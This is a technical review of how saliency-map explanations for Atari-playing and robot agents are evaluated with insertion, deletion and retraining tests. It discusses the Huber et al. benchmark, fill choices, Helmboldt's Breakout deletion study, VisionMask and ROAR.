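Huber and colleagues tuned on ten Pac-Man frames because running every combination on 1,000 frames would have taken far too long. They compared 22 candidate sets of ten, some random and some from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that summarizes an agent's play by picking important, varied frames. On the best set, 28 versions of Occlusion Sensitivity ranked in almost the same order as on the full 1,000 frames, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for the advantage and 0.95 for the Q-value.

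This is good evidence that ten frames are enough for comparing versions of Occlusion Sensitivity, at least for the patch sizes checked (4 to 10 pixels). They may not be enough for other methods. For SARFA with circles of radius 2, the tuning score was 1.46 with black circles and 0.55 with blurred ones. But on all 1,000 Pac-Man frames, the blurred version has the higher average over the two fills, both for the Q-value (0.81 against 0.80) and for the advantage (0.68 against 0.48). The blurred version takes about six seconds per map, so the time limit would have excluded it anyway.

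Tuning on the insertion score makes the comparison fairer in one way, because no method is likely to come last merely through a poor choice of patch size. However, it makes a high insertion score weaker evidence of faithfulness, since Huber and colleagues chose the settings to raise that score. The tuning may have exploited quirks of the test, which, for example, gives higher scores to maps that rank threats last when the output is the Q-value. This is a bigger worry than settings that happen to suit the ten tuning frames, because the other 990 Pac-Man frames and the other three games played no part in the tuning.

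Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, go much further in this direction. They train a network to produce saliency maps for image classifiers by directly optimizing the area under the insertion and deletion curves. This is a sensible way to get faithful maps if that area is what we mean by faithfulness. Otherwise, the network may learn to produce maps that score well without being faithful. Møller and colleagues therefore also measured how much of an image they had to hide, in the order given by the map, before the classifier changed its prediction. For one classifier, they had to hide 17% with their maps and 24% with RISE. This is reassuring, although the measure is closely related to the deletion curve. Huber and colleagues did not check their chosen settings against a second measure of fidelity. They left the parameter-randomization test out of the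 tuning because it can show that a method doesn't work but can't rank the methods that do.

### Black fill

The table shows the mean area under the insertion curve when the test starts from a black canvas. The highest value in each row is in bold. The three LIME numbers are for Felzenszwalb, Quickshift and SLIC, in that order. Numbers are comparable only within a row, since the Q-values are relative to the real frame and the advantages are not.

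| Black fill | Occlusion | Noise | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Q-value** | | | | | | |
| Pac-Man | **3.08** | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 / 2.49 / 2.47 | 0.53 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | **7.48** / 5.80 / 6.12 | 2.13 |
| Frostbite | **5.65** | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 2.71 / 5.12 / 3.25 | 0.51 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.02 / 1.08 / **1.11** | 0.56 |
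| **Advantage** | | | | | | |
| Pac-Man | 1.23 | 0.15 | **1.70** | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.94 / 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.24 / 0.24 / **0.71** | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | 0.59 | 0.20 | **1.22** | 0.25 | 0.26 / 0.28 / 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 0.28 | 0.26 | **0.59** | 0.21 | 0.24 / 0.25 / 0.29 | 0.13 |

With black fill, the methods beat the random map in 54 of 56 comparisons. When measured by the Q-value, Occlusion Sensitivity leads the best version of LIME by only about 10% in Pac-Man and Frostbite, where it ranks first. It is slightly behind LIME in Space Invaders. When measured by the advantage, SARFA leads in every game except Breakout, and its score is about twice the next best in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

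The ranking of the methods depends heavily on which of the agent's outputs is measured. In Pac-Man, SARFA scores highest for the advantage but far behind Occlusion Sensitivity and LIME for the Q-value. A user who wants to know why the agent turned left would therefore choose the wrong method if they relied on the Q-value scores.

Noise Sensitivity barely beats the random map on the Q-value in Pac-Man and Frostbite. This could be because it blurs parts of the frame, whereas Occlusion Sensitivity paints them black, or because it ranks threats near the top, which lowers the Q-value curve. If the ranking of threats is the cause, the score understates how well Noise Sensitivity finds the things that matter.

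The Pac-Man score display, which SARFA's maps left out and the other methods often marked, fits this contrast. If the agent uses the display only to judge how well the game is going, restoring it early should help on the Q-value test and do little on the advantage test. A good player would use it only that way, but this Pac-Man agent plays badly and may have learned to move differently at different scores. Huber and colleagues also report only an impression from the maps they looked at, without a count. A more direct test would be to hide only the display and compare the changes in the Q-value and the advantage.

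### Random fill

| Random fill | Occlusion | Noise | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Q-value** | | | | | | |
| Pac-Man | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | **1.10** | 0.46 / 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Breakout | −0.72 | −1.01 | −3.19 | −0.97 | −0.98 / **−0.48** / −0.53 | −2.21 |
| Frostbite | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.73 | **0.92** | 0.75 / 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Space Invaders | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.80 | **−0.39** | −1.12 / −0.81 / −0.88 | −1.10 |
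| **Advantage** | | | | | | |
| Pac-Man | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | **−0.01** | −0.43 / −0.44 / −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | −0.42 | −1.52 | −0.92 | **0.85** | −0.70 / −0.54 / −0.05 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.24 / 0.23 | **0.40** |
| Space Invaders | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.87 / 0.76 / 0.87 | **0.89** |

When the canvas is random noise, the methods beat the random map in only 21 of 56 comparisons. The maps and agents are unchanged, so the whole difference comes from the fill. SARFA's scores drop the most. On the advantage, it did very well with black fill but now scores below the random map in all four games.

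In Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random map has a higher advantage score than all seven methods, even though their settings were tuned partly on this kind of test. Its lead is tiny (0.40 against 0.38 for Noise Sensitivity in Frostbite, and 0.89 against 0.87 for two versions of LIME in Space Invaders), and the scores vary a great deal from frame to frame, so we shouldn't conclude that random maps are better.

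The most likely reason is that most of the methods cover parts of the frame with black. A black patch over dark background changes the input very little, so Occlusion Sensitivity gives nearly the same score to all the empty space on the screen, and the test restores that space in a nearly arbitrary order. That order affects the score when the canvas is noisy, but not when it is black. Covering objects with black shows how the agent responds when they disappear, while the noisy test also depends on how it responds when spurious objects appear.

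This can't be the full explanation, because RISE also fills with black but beats the random map in six of the eight rows. RISE's maps are smooth, so the test restores whole regions at a time instead of scattered pixels, which may let the agent recognize something sooner. Over both tables, RISE beats the random map in 14 of 16 rows, more than any other method. Huber and colleagues call it the closest thing to a method that suits every version of the test. It rarely ranks near the top with black fill, though, and it does particularly badly on the advantage, where its Pac-Man score is 0.21 against 1.70 for SARFA.

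### Changing a method's own fill

During tuning, Huber and colleagues noticed that the results depended on the color of the patches. They therefore ran two more versions on all the frames, with the other settings unchanged: Occlusion Sensitivity with gray patches instead of black, and SARFA with blurred circles instead of black ones. The table shows Q-value scores for Occlusion Sensitivity and advantage scores for SARFA because each method did best on that output.

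| | Black test fill: method uses black | Black test fill: method uses gray or blur | Random test fill: method uses black | Random test fill: method uses gray or blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Occlusion, Q-value** | | | | |
| Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 2.98 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.99 | −0.72 | −0.83 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 3.54 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.48 | −0.70 | 0.07 |
| **SARFA, advantage** | | | | |
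| Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.23 | −0.74 | 1.12 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.21 | −0.92 | −0.40 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 1.02 |

For Pac-Man, switching from black to gray patches raises the score of Occlusion Sensitivity with random fill from 0.54 to 2.98, well above the 1.10 of RISE, which had led. The same switch lowers Occlusion Sensitivity's score with black fill from 3.08 to 0.32, below the random map's 0.53. A researcher who ran only one of the two tests would have drawn a confident conclusion about the best patch color, but the other test would have supported the opposite conclusion.

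Gray Occlusion Sensitivity also scores highest on the Q-value with random fill in Frostbite and Space Invaders. On the advantage, blurred SARFA scores highest in Pac-Man and Frostbite and is just behind gray Occlusion Sensitivity in Space Invaders (1.02 against 1.04). So when the methods use a more suitable fill, the random maps no longer score highest in the two cases where they did before.

Gray may suit the noisy canvas because uniform noise averages to medium gray over many pixels. A gray patch on a dark background also adds a visible object, as noise does. SARFA with blur behaved much like Occlusion Sensitivity with gray, doing well with random fill and poorly with black. This is more surprising, because Greydanus and colleagues adopted blurring to avoid choosing an arbitrary color.

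These reversals also expose a weakness in the tuning score, which averages over the two fills. On the Pac-Man Q-value, black Occlusion Sensitivity averages 1.81 and gray averages 1.65, so the two versions look almost equally good, although each is excellent in one test and worse than random in the other. Huber and colleagues had hoped that tuning on the average would find settings that work for both fills, but for Occlusion Sensitivity it picked the version that does very well on only one.

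Rankings of methods for image classifiers may depend less on the fill. Møller and colleagues scored three methods on one classifier with noise, zero and blurred fills. The scores varied a good deal, with their own method's ranging from 0.26 to 0.47, but their method always ranked first and RISE second. This is a small sample, however, and the study never varied a method's own fill separately from the test's.

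### Breakout

Breakout is the exception to most of these patterns. LIME has the highest score in three of the four tests, and with SLIC it comes first or second in all four original comparisons. With black fill, its three versions score between 5.80 and 7.48 on the Q-value, while no other method exceeds 3.39. SARFA scores below the random map on the Q-value, and Occlusion Sensitivity scores below it on the advantage, even though both methods use the same black fill as the test. Gray patches don't help Occlusion Sensitivity on the Q-value with random fill either.

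Huber and colleagues don't explain the exception. Hiding a single patch of 2 × 2 pixels may hardly affect the agent because the wall contains many interchangeable bricks, whereas LIME hides many superpixels at once and can detect their joint effect. But RISE also hides many places at once, and its Q-value score with black fill is only slightly higher than that of Occlusion Sensitivity. The shape of the superpixels may therefore matter too, since they follow the outlines of objects and the test then restores whole objects together. It is also possible that settings tuned on Pac-Man frames suit Breakout badly and that this affects LIME less.

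The Breakout scores are also the hardest to interpret. Even a random map scores 2.13 on the Q-value with black fill, although every curve ends at 1. Scores also vary more across frames than in any other game. It would be risky to recommend LIME for agents in general based on this game, or to dismiss the result as chance.

### Narrower questions than "what mattered most"

Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods identifies, in general, which part of the screen mattered most to the agent's decision. Each is suited to a narrower question, which depends on the fill and on whether the user asks about the value of the state or the choice of action. For Pac-Man, SARFA with black circles shows which objects' presence affected the choice of action, while Occlusion Sensitivity with black patches shows which objects affected the agent's estimate of the state's value. Huber and colleagues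 advise researchers to decide on the question first and then search for the method and settings that suit it.

They think a good set of explanations should reflect the difference between value and choice, because that difference is part of how a DQN works. But they see the dependence on fill as a possible flaw in the methods, because nothing in the agent corresponds to a preference for gray patches over black ones.

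Like the methods, the insertion test depends on the choice of fill. Shanklin and colleagues formally define the insertion score as the expected output over a series of partly restored inputs, with a fill that doesn't depend on the map. Changing the fill changes these inputs, so the score then measures a different quantity. Because every insertion score depends on a fill, we can't use one to determine, independently of that choice, whether the gray or the black version of Occlusion Sensitivity is more faithful.

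Even with one fill and one output, there may be no single answer to what mattered most. Suppose that restoring only the ball brings the output to 0.5, while restoring only the paddle or only the bricks brings it to 0.1. Restoring the paddle and the bricks together brings it to 0.9, and any other pair brings it to 0.6. The ball is then the most useful single object, but the most useful pair is the paddle and the bricks, so no ranking can be best for both one object and two. Møller and colleagues point out that a ranking can be optimal at every cutoff only if each best set contains the next smaller best set, which they consider unrealistic for many real networks.

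Matching the fill to the question doesn't guarantee a high score for a method that uses the same fill, as the advantage scores for Breakout show. Occlusion Sensitivity paints only one patch black at a time, so a high score shows that the effects of single patches predict the effects of many patches together. But with black fill, the score measures only the agent's response to black fill.

The advice is also harder to follow than it sounds, because the effect of a fill depends on the game. A black fill deletes an object only where the background is also black. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) uses blue as the background color for Ms. Pac-Man, and conversion to grayscale makes that blue dark but not necessarily black. A black patch in this game may therefore leave a faint mark instead of deleting the object.

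### Later tests

No published study appears to have repeated the benchmark with the same methods, fills and outputs. This gap matters because Huber and colleagues used only one trained network per game, so when Breakout gives a different result from Pac-Man, we can't tell whether the game or the network is responsible. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most studies of saliency maps for agents either propose a new method or build saliency into a new agent, which may partly explain the gap.

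*Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Helmboldt, 2022) ran a related test, applying deletion to a DQN that plays Breakout. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also compared SARFA and Noise Sensitivity with gradient-based methods on Breakout and Pong, but used other measures and each method's default settings.

Zuo and colleagues came closest to repeating the test by Huber and colleagues, reporting insertion scores for four of the five methods on Ms. Pac-Man. They used the background color as fill and measured the probability of the agent's chosen action, so their test is closer to the advantage version than to the Q-value version. RISE scored 45.7%, LIME 37.7% and SARFA 15.6%. In the same game, Huber and colleagues had found that SARFA scored far higher than both RISE and LIME on the advantage version with black fill. Zuo and colleagues also used a different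 kind of agent and different settings for the methods, so any of several changes could have reversed the order.

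## What do deletion tests and tests on newer agents show?

Blacking out a small set of pixels can ruin an agent's play, but maps that mark very different objects can all pass this deletion test. On newer agents, a method can score well on deletion and badly on insertion for the same frames. Most of this evidence comes from a master's thesis that deleted pixels while a DQN played Breakout, and a conference paper that scored six methods on single frames from six games and simulators.

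### Deleting pixels while the agent plays

Helmboldt ran the deletion test during whole games. At every step, a saliency method computes a map for the action the agent would choose from the real frames. The procedure then blacks out the highest-scored pixels, the agent chooses again from the altered frames, and the game carries out this second choice. The result is the agent's game score as a percentage of its normal score. Because this design measures how well the agent plays, it avoids having to choose between Q-value and advantage or normalize them.

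Helmboldt trained two agents with the same network and settings. One received a signal that the game was over each time it lost a life, and it learned to score 380 points. The other received no such signal and scored 38.

Three of the eight methods are RISE and two versions of LIME. The other five use the network's internal values. Plain gradients are the simplest, and SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the frame. GradCAM finds the regions that drive the last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies GradCAM's coarse map by the plain gradients. The fifth is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues tested by flipping the pixels of handwritten digits.

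For each method, the agent played one game at each amount of deletion, up to 10% of the frame. Helmboldt looked for the smallest deletion that brought the score below 5% of normal. For the strong agent, that threshold is about five bricks, and an agent that pressed buttons at random scored no more than that in 99% of 1,000 games.

| Method | Weak agent | Strong agent | What the deletion removed |
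|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.3% | 0.5% | The ball and a few pixels of the paddle |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% | A patch of bricks on the right |
| Plain gradients | 1.4% | 1.5% | The ball in some frames, and parts of the lower bricks |
| Guided GradCAM | 1.6% | 2.4% | Connected areas, sometimes with the ball or paddle |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 2.0% | 4.6% | Stripes of middle and upper bricks |
| LIME, Quickshift | never | 1.4% | Bricks in the upper right (weak agent) or a middle row (strong agent) |
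| GradCAM | never | 2.7% | The top rows of the frame (weak agent) or large patches (strong agent) |
| SmoothGrad | never | never | Mostly empty background |

In an 84 × 84 frame, 0.3% is 21 pixels and 1.4% is about 99. The ball covers only a few pixels in each of the four stacked frames, so 21 pixels are probably enough to hide it.

SmoothGrad's failure surprised Helmboldt, since averaging should make a gradient map cleaner. The likely cause is that the added noise puts specks in the empty space below the bricks, where normally only the ball appears, and the network reacts to them. The map then ranks empty space highly, and painting those pixels black changes nothing because they are already black.

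### One game per setting and no random pixels

A single game is a noisy measurement. The weak agent's score sometimes doubled when SmoothGrad or GradCAM determined which pixels to delete, which is hard to explain except by luck or the agent's erratic play. This agent's threshold is also very low, because 5% of 38 points is less than two points.

Recording the first time a noisy curve crosses a line adds to the problem, because one bad game can set the threshold. If deletion cuts an agent's average score to 20% of normal and one game in ten falls below 5%, there is a 65% chance that at least one game falls below 5% over ten settings, even though the average stays well above it. Several of the thresholds seem to be early crossings of this kind. With RISE, the strong agent's score first fell below 5% at 1.4% deletion but stayed below only from 4.6%. With plain gradients, it first fell below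 5% at 1.5% deletion and stayed below from 4%. Helmboldt notes that if the curve were smoothed, Guided GradCAM would not have reached the threshold for the weak agent at all.

The differences between 1.4% and 1.5% in the table are therefore not meaningful. LRP's result for the strong agent is much more reliable, because the score fell below the threshold at 0.5% and stayed below it at every larger amount. The games played at those larger amounts partly substitute for repeats.

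Helmboldt measured how an agent scores with random actions, but did not try deleting random pixels. Random deletion would probably do little damage at these amounts, since most of a Breakout frame is already black. A harder comparison for LRP would be a program that finds and deletes the ball without using the network. It might do as well as LRP, because an agent that can't see the ball can hardly return it. LRP's excellent score is therefore good evidence that its maps highlight the ball, but weaker evidence that they reflect this particular network.

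For the bricks, a suitable control would delete a patch of the same size elsewhere in the wall. *See like a Robot* (2026) uses a similar control on a robot policy whose input images store a position in space at each pixel. On eight pick-and-place tasks, masking the robot and the target object lowered the success rate. The robot still succeeded 51.5% of the time when the same mask covered an irrelevant part of the image, and 52.5% of the time when the mask consisted of the same number of scattered pixels. The masks were based on the objects' locations rather than a saliency map, but the same two controls would work for the top pixels of any map.

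### Ball or bricks?

In Helmboldt's comparison, the methods that use the network's internal values generally highlighted the ball, the paddle and the lower bricks, while RISE and LIME highlighted bricks higher up. Deleting the regions those two highlighted left the ball and paddle fully visible, which would hardly bother a human player, but the strong agent's score collapsed. Helmboldt concludes that both kinds of map are correct and recommends using LRP and RISE together.

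Both maps can be correct if the agent needs to see the ball and the bricks to play well. But then each map leaves out something important and still gets a good deletion score, as in the earlier example where the agent needs to see both ghosts.

The two families also measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to one pixel, while RISE hides about half of the screen at a time. RISE and LIME explained the Q-value, which depends on the points still to be won, so they could mark bricks even if the bricks did not affect the agent's next move. This can't be the whole explanation, because deleting the bricks changed how well the agent played.

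*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Charlotte Beylier and colleagues, gives better evidence that bricks affect a DQN's moves. They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four learning algorithms and used LRP to measure how much relevance each object received. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of the relevance in the DQN agents, but only about 20% in agents trained with A2C or PPO, two algorithms that learn a policy directly. Changing the color of the bricks eliminated almost all of the DQN agents' reward but barely affected the reward of the A2C and PPO agents. Recoloring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of them.

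Beylier and colleagues also traced part of this reliance to the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which a DQN learns. With a larger buffer, the bricks' share of relevance rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recolored bricks. The share of relevance and the behavior changed together, as we would expect if the maps reflected something real in the network.

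However, their results don't fit a simple split between families of methods. They found that the DQN strongly preferred bricks whether they used LRP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad or a blur-based perturbation method, whereas Helmboldt's LRP maps led to the ball being deleted. The studies may differ because they summarize maps differently. Suppose the bricks cover 1,000 pixels and receive 60% of the relevance, while the ball covers 10 pixels and receives 20%. The average ball pixel then has 2% and the average brick pixel 0.06%. The same map can therefore correctly lead a deletion test to remove the ball first and a sum over objects to rank the bricks first.

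### VisionMask, a network that draws maps

The second study tests a new method, VisionMask. Zuo and colleagues object that methods like SARFA disturb one small region at a time and so miss the joint effect of several regions. An agent shown only the parts of the frame that such a map marks may not choose the action it chose from the full frame. They therefore trained a network to produce maps whose marked parts lead the agent to the same action.

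VisionMask takes a frame and returns one map for every available action, with values between 0 and 1. Each map m turns the frame s into a masked frame,

s · m + r · (1 − m)

where r is the fill. Pixels with a value near 1 stay visible, and pixels near 0 disappear into the fill. During training, the agent sees the masked frames but its own weights stay fixed, so each agent needs its own VisionMask. The training objective has three parts:

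- **Action.** When the agent sees the frame through the map of its original action, it should choose that action. This action's raw score should also be higher through its own map than through the maps of other actions.
- **Remainder.** When the agent sees only what the map leaves out, it should have no preference among the actions.
- **Area.** The map should cover only a small part of the frame. Without this condition, the network could mark everything.

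The first half of the action part is easy to write down. If z(i, j) is the agent's raw score for action j when it sees the frame through the map of action i, and a is its original action, the network minimizes

−log [ exp z(a, a) / Σⱼ exp z(a, j) ]

up to a constant factor. The fraction is the probability that the agent gives to its original action when it sees the frame through that action's map.

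The paper compares VisionMask with LIME, RISE, Noise Sensitivity, SARFA and Explainer, an older mask-drawing network for image classifiers. It tests them on Super Mario Bros., three Atari games (Enduro, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man), the shooting game VizDoom and a highway-driving simulator. The Mario and Atari agents are ready-made PPO agents, which output action probabilities. For VizDoom and the driving simulator, Zuo and colleagues trained their own DQNs. For each Atari game, they used 8,000 frames to train VisionMask and 1,000 others for the tests.

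Insertion and deletion scores are areas under the curve for the probability of the agent's original action. Accuracy is the share of frames in which the agent still chooses that action after the map has masked the frame. These are the results for Ms. Pac-Man:

| Ms. Pac-Man | Accuracy (%) | Deletion (%, lower is better) | Insertion (%, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionMask | 98.7 | 17.0 | 62.8 |
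| Explainer | 97.6 | 19.6 | 59.2 |
| RISE | 92.6 | 26.2 | 45.7 |
| LIME | 84.5 | 32.7 | 37.7 |
| SARFA | 42.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 46.1 | 39.1 | 14.2 |

VisionMask scores best on all three measures. It also has the best accuracy and insertion score in each of the other environments, and the best deletion score in all but Super Mario Bros., where RISE does slightly better (18.9 against VisionMask's 20.4).

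Accuracy is the weakest of the three measures, because it depends on how much of the frame a map leaves visible. A map with the value 1 everywhere would score 100% without showing which pixels matter. Zuo and colleagues observe that RISE's maps include almost all pixels, which probably helps its accuracy. Insertion and deletion avoid this problem because they use only the map's ranking of pixels.

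We can learn little about the maps from the highway scores. That simulator has five actions, so an agent with no preference would give each a probability of 20%. The deletion scores of all six methods lie between 19.8 and 20.9, and the insertion scores between 22.1 and 25.8. The DQN's Q-values are probably so close together that a softmax turns them into nearly equal probabilities, whichever pixels are visible.

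### When deletion and insertion disagree

In Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA has the second-best deletion score but the second-worst insertion score. The other five methods rank in the same order on both tests, so the two rankings differ only in SARFA's position. SARFA is also second-best on deletion and second-worst on insertion in Seaquest, with scores of 7.6 and 8.7. In Enduro the exception is RISE, which ranks last on deletion and second on insertion, although the scores there are close together.

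Different fills can't explain SARFA's result, because the pseudocode of Zuo and colleagues uses the same fill for both tests. A better explanation is that SARFA's perturbations, like the start of a deletion curve, leave most of the frame in place. An insertion test starts from an almost empty screen, where the agent may barely respond to a ghost without a maze around it. RISE, which hides many places at once, does much better on the insertion test. But Noise Sensitivity also disturbs one spot at a time and comes last on both tests, so the size of the perturbation can't be the only factor.

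Because both tests use the same fill, deleting the top 30% of pixels gives the same image as inserting the bottom 70%. A map's deletion curve is therefore the insertion curve of the map with its ranking reversed, read from right to left. If both curves cover the whole frame, Noise Sensitivity's deletion score of 39.1 is also the insertion score of its reversed map, far above the 14.2 of the map itself. In that case, showing the agent the pixels that Noise Sensitivity ranks lowest restores its original action better than showing it the ones ranked highest.

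This gives us a rough random baseline, which the paper does not report. Reversing a random map produces another random map, so its expected insertion and deletion scores are equal. Møller and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, so a random map should average zero. For Ms. Pac-Man, the differences are 45.8 for VisionMask, 39.6 for Explainer, 19.5 for RISE, 5.0 for LIME, −3.2 for SARFA and −24.9 for Noise Sensitivity. Zero is only an approximate baseline because the pseudocode allows the curves to stop at an unspecified fraction of the frame. If they stopped early, a random map would tend to have a negative difference, because deletion would cover mostly intact frames and insertion mostly empty ones.

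A single combined score would also hide the difference between SARFA's deletion and insertion results. Removing the pixels its maps highlight disturbs the agent's choice, but those pixels alone are not enough to produce that choice. A user who wants to know what would have changed the agent's choice could reasonably prefer SARFA to RISE for this game, despite SARFA's negative combined score.

### A training objective close to the test

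VisionMask's training objective resembles the tests used to evaluate it. The action part of the objective rewards a high probability for the original action when only the marked pixels are visible, which is what an insertion curve measures. The remainder part rewards equal probabilities for all actions when the marked pixels are removed, which should lower the deletion curve. The accuracy test is even more similar to the training, because it checks the agent's choice on the same kind of masked frame that VisionMask saw in training. For image classifiers, *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network directly on the insertion and deletion scores, as Møller and colleagues do.

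This gives VisionMask an advantage over LIME, RISE, Noise Sensitivity and SARFA in the comparison. VisionMask trained on 8,000 frames per Atari game to learn what makes one particular agent repeat its action when one particular fill is used. The other four methods had no such training, and some of them normally use a different fill from the test's. In the benchmark by Huber and colleagues, that kind of mismatch greatly lowered the scores of several methods.

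Explainer is a fairer comparison because it is also a trained network. VisionMask's lead over Explainer is smaller, with 62.8 against 59.2 for insertion in Ms. Pac-Man and 17.0 against 19.6 for deletion. In Super Mario Bros., its insertion lead is much larger, at 67.6 against 49.0.

The result is still informative despite the resemblance. The test frames were not used in training, although successive frames of a game can be nearly identical. Training also optimizes one masked frame per map, while the tests use a whole ranking of pixels. VisionMask clearly learned something about which pixels restore the agent's action. But a high score mainly confirms that the training worked, and is weaker evidence of whether the maps would do well on a measure not used in training.

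Zuo and colleagues provide some different evidence by removing marked objects from individual frames. In Seaquest, an agent that was firing at a shark stopped firing when they removed the shark. In one frame of Super Mario Bros., removing a brick wall changed Mario's action, but removing the ground behind him did not. The second case is more convincing because it includes a control. Both are selected examples, though, and Zuo and colleagues don't report how often such removals left the action unchanged.

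### What changes with the fill

On Super Mario Bros., Zuo and colleagues tried four fills for VisionMask: the background color, black, the dataset's average color, and a blur.

| Fill | Accuracy (%) | Deletion (%, lower is better) | Insertion (%, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 97.8 | 20.4 | 67.5 |
| Black | 95.9 | 16.8 | 51.7 |
| Average color | 97.6 | 18.2 | 54.5 |
| Blur | 94.4 | 25.0 | 56.9 |

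The black fill gives the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. This could happen even if the maps were equally good, because a fill that makes the agent less likely to take its original action lowers both curves. The background fill gives the best insertion score but the third-best deletion score, and Zuo and colleagues chose it as the best balance across all their measures.

The range for insertion, from 51.7 to 67.5, is almost as large as VisionMask's lead over Explainer in this game. The table covers only VisionMask, so it doesn't show whether another fill would change the order of the methods. It also doesn't separate the fill's effect on training from its effect on the test, because both the training formula and the test use the fill.

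Other design choices matter about as much, and here too the best version depends on which of the two tests we use. Changing the architecture of the network that draws the maps lowers VisionMask's insertion score in this game from 67.5 to 56.5 or 56.8, but slightly improves its deletion score, from 20.4 to 19.6 or 19.7.

### Deletion and insertion on a robot policy

A similar disagreement appears in *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026), a robot study that includes a random baseline. Kim and Park tested a policy that controls a simulated robot arm using two cameras, readings of the arm's position and a written instruction. They divided each task into phases and scored blocks, where a block is one type of input during one phase. For deletion, they replaced the one to five highest-scored blocks, reran the task from the start and measured how much the success rate fell. For insertion, they kept only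 those blocks and measured how much the success rate recovered. They used 30 tasks, with 16 repeats of each.

Higher is better in both columns, since the deletion score here is the loss of success.

| Method of scoring blocks | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA: average effect on success over many combinations of blocks | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Leave-one-out: effect on success of replacing one block | 0.780 | 0.017 |
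| Static perturbation: immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Like SARFA and Occlusion Sensitivity, leave-one-out changes one thing and keeps everything else in place. It is nearly as good as IMPACT-VLA at deletion but much worse at insertion. The order of leave-one-out and static perturbation reverses between the two tests, but their confidence intervals overlap on both, so the reversal may be due to chance.

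Replacing blocks in random order produces about a third of the best method's deletion score, so a drop in performance alone is weak evidence that a ranking is faithful. All the insertion scores are low because the robot rarely succeeds with only a few blocks intact.

Kim and Park also repeated the scoring with four fills: an average image, gray, blur and noise. The rankings of the blocks correlated at 0.73 to 0.82 between fills, so the choice of fill mattered much less than in the Atari benchmark, where it caused reversals. This may be partly because a block covers a whole camera image for an entire phase, so no fill can leave half an object visible or add a stray shape to an otherwise normal frame.

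## Can an agent's response to masked frames mislead?

An agent's response to masked frames can mislead. Masking part of a frame may change the Q-values because the agent has lost information it needs or because the frame is unlike any it saw in training, and the insertion or deletion curve can look the same either way. Researchers have developed remedies for image classifiers, but most of them need a lot of computation or give distorted measurements when an agent gathers its own data. The curves can also give better scores to saliency methods that resemble the test, they change with details of the setup, and a map can be optimized to score well on them.

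### Frames the agent has never seen

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how unfamiliar images affect a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The classifier correctly labeled 76.68% of the intact photographs, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average color. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

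Comparing each map with a random one partly addresses this problem, because the test hides the same number of pixels for every map at any point on the curve. A large lead over the random map therefore suggests that the order of the pixels matters. But frames with the same number of hidden pixels may not be equally strange to the agent. A thousand black pixels scattered over a maze may confuse it more or less than one black block of the same size.

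A masked game frame can also look like a normal frame from a different situation. If we black out the ball in Breakout, the agent sees roughly what it would see before launching a new ball. If we black out a ghost in Pac-Man, the corridor looks safe. The agent may then correctly assign a higher Q-value to the masked frame than to the real one, because the mask has changed the situation shown as well as hiding information.

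### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute a map for every image in the training and test sets, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average color, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means a better map. By this measure, plain gradients and two other popular methods were no better than choosing pixels at random, although they had seemed to work when the network was not retrained.

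However, ROAR tests a different network from the one the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't drop, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information.

Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label. They deleted the other 12 first, which should be the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the informative features had been deleted first. With retraining, accuracy held up until the 12 were gone, which they consider the correct result.

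Their formula for the data suggests another reading. All 16 features contain the same random disturbance in different amounts, so a fitted linear model uses the 12 "uninformative" features to cancel the disturbance in the other 4. The original model therefore depended on those 12, but a retrained model can learn to cancel the disturbance with the 4 alone. ROAR identified the features that contain information about the label. Faithfulness concerns the features the original model used, and the test without retraining came closer to identifying those.

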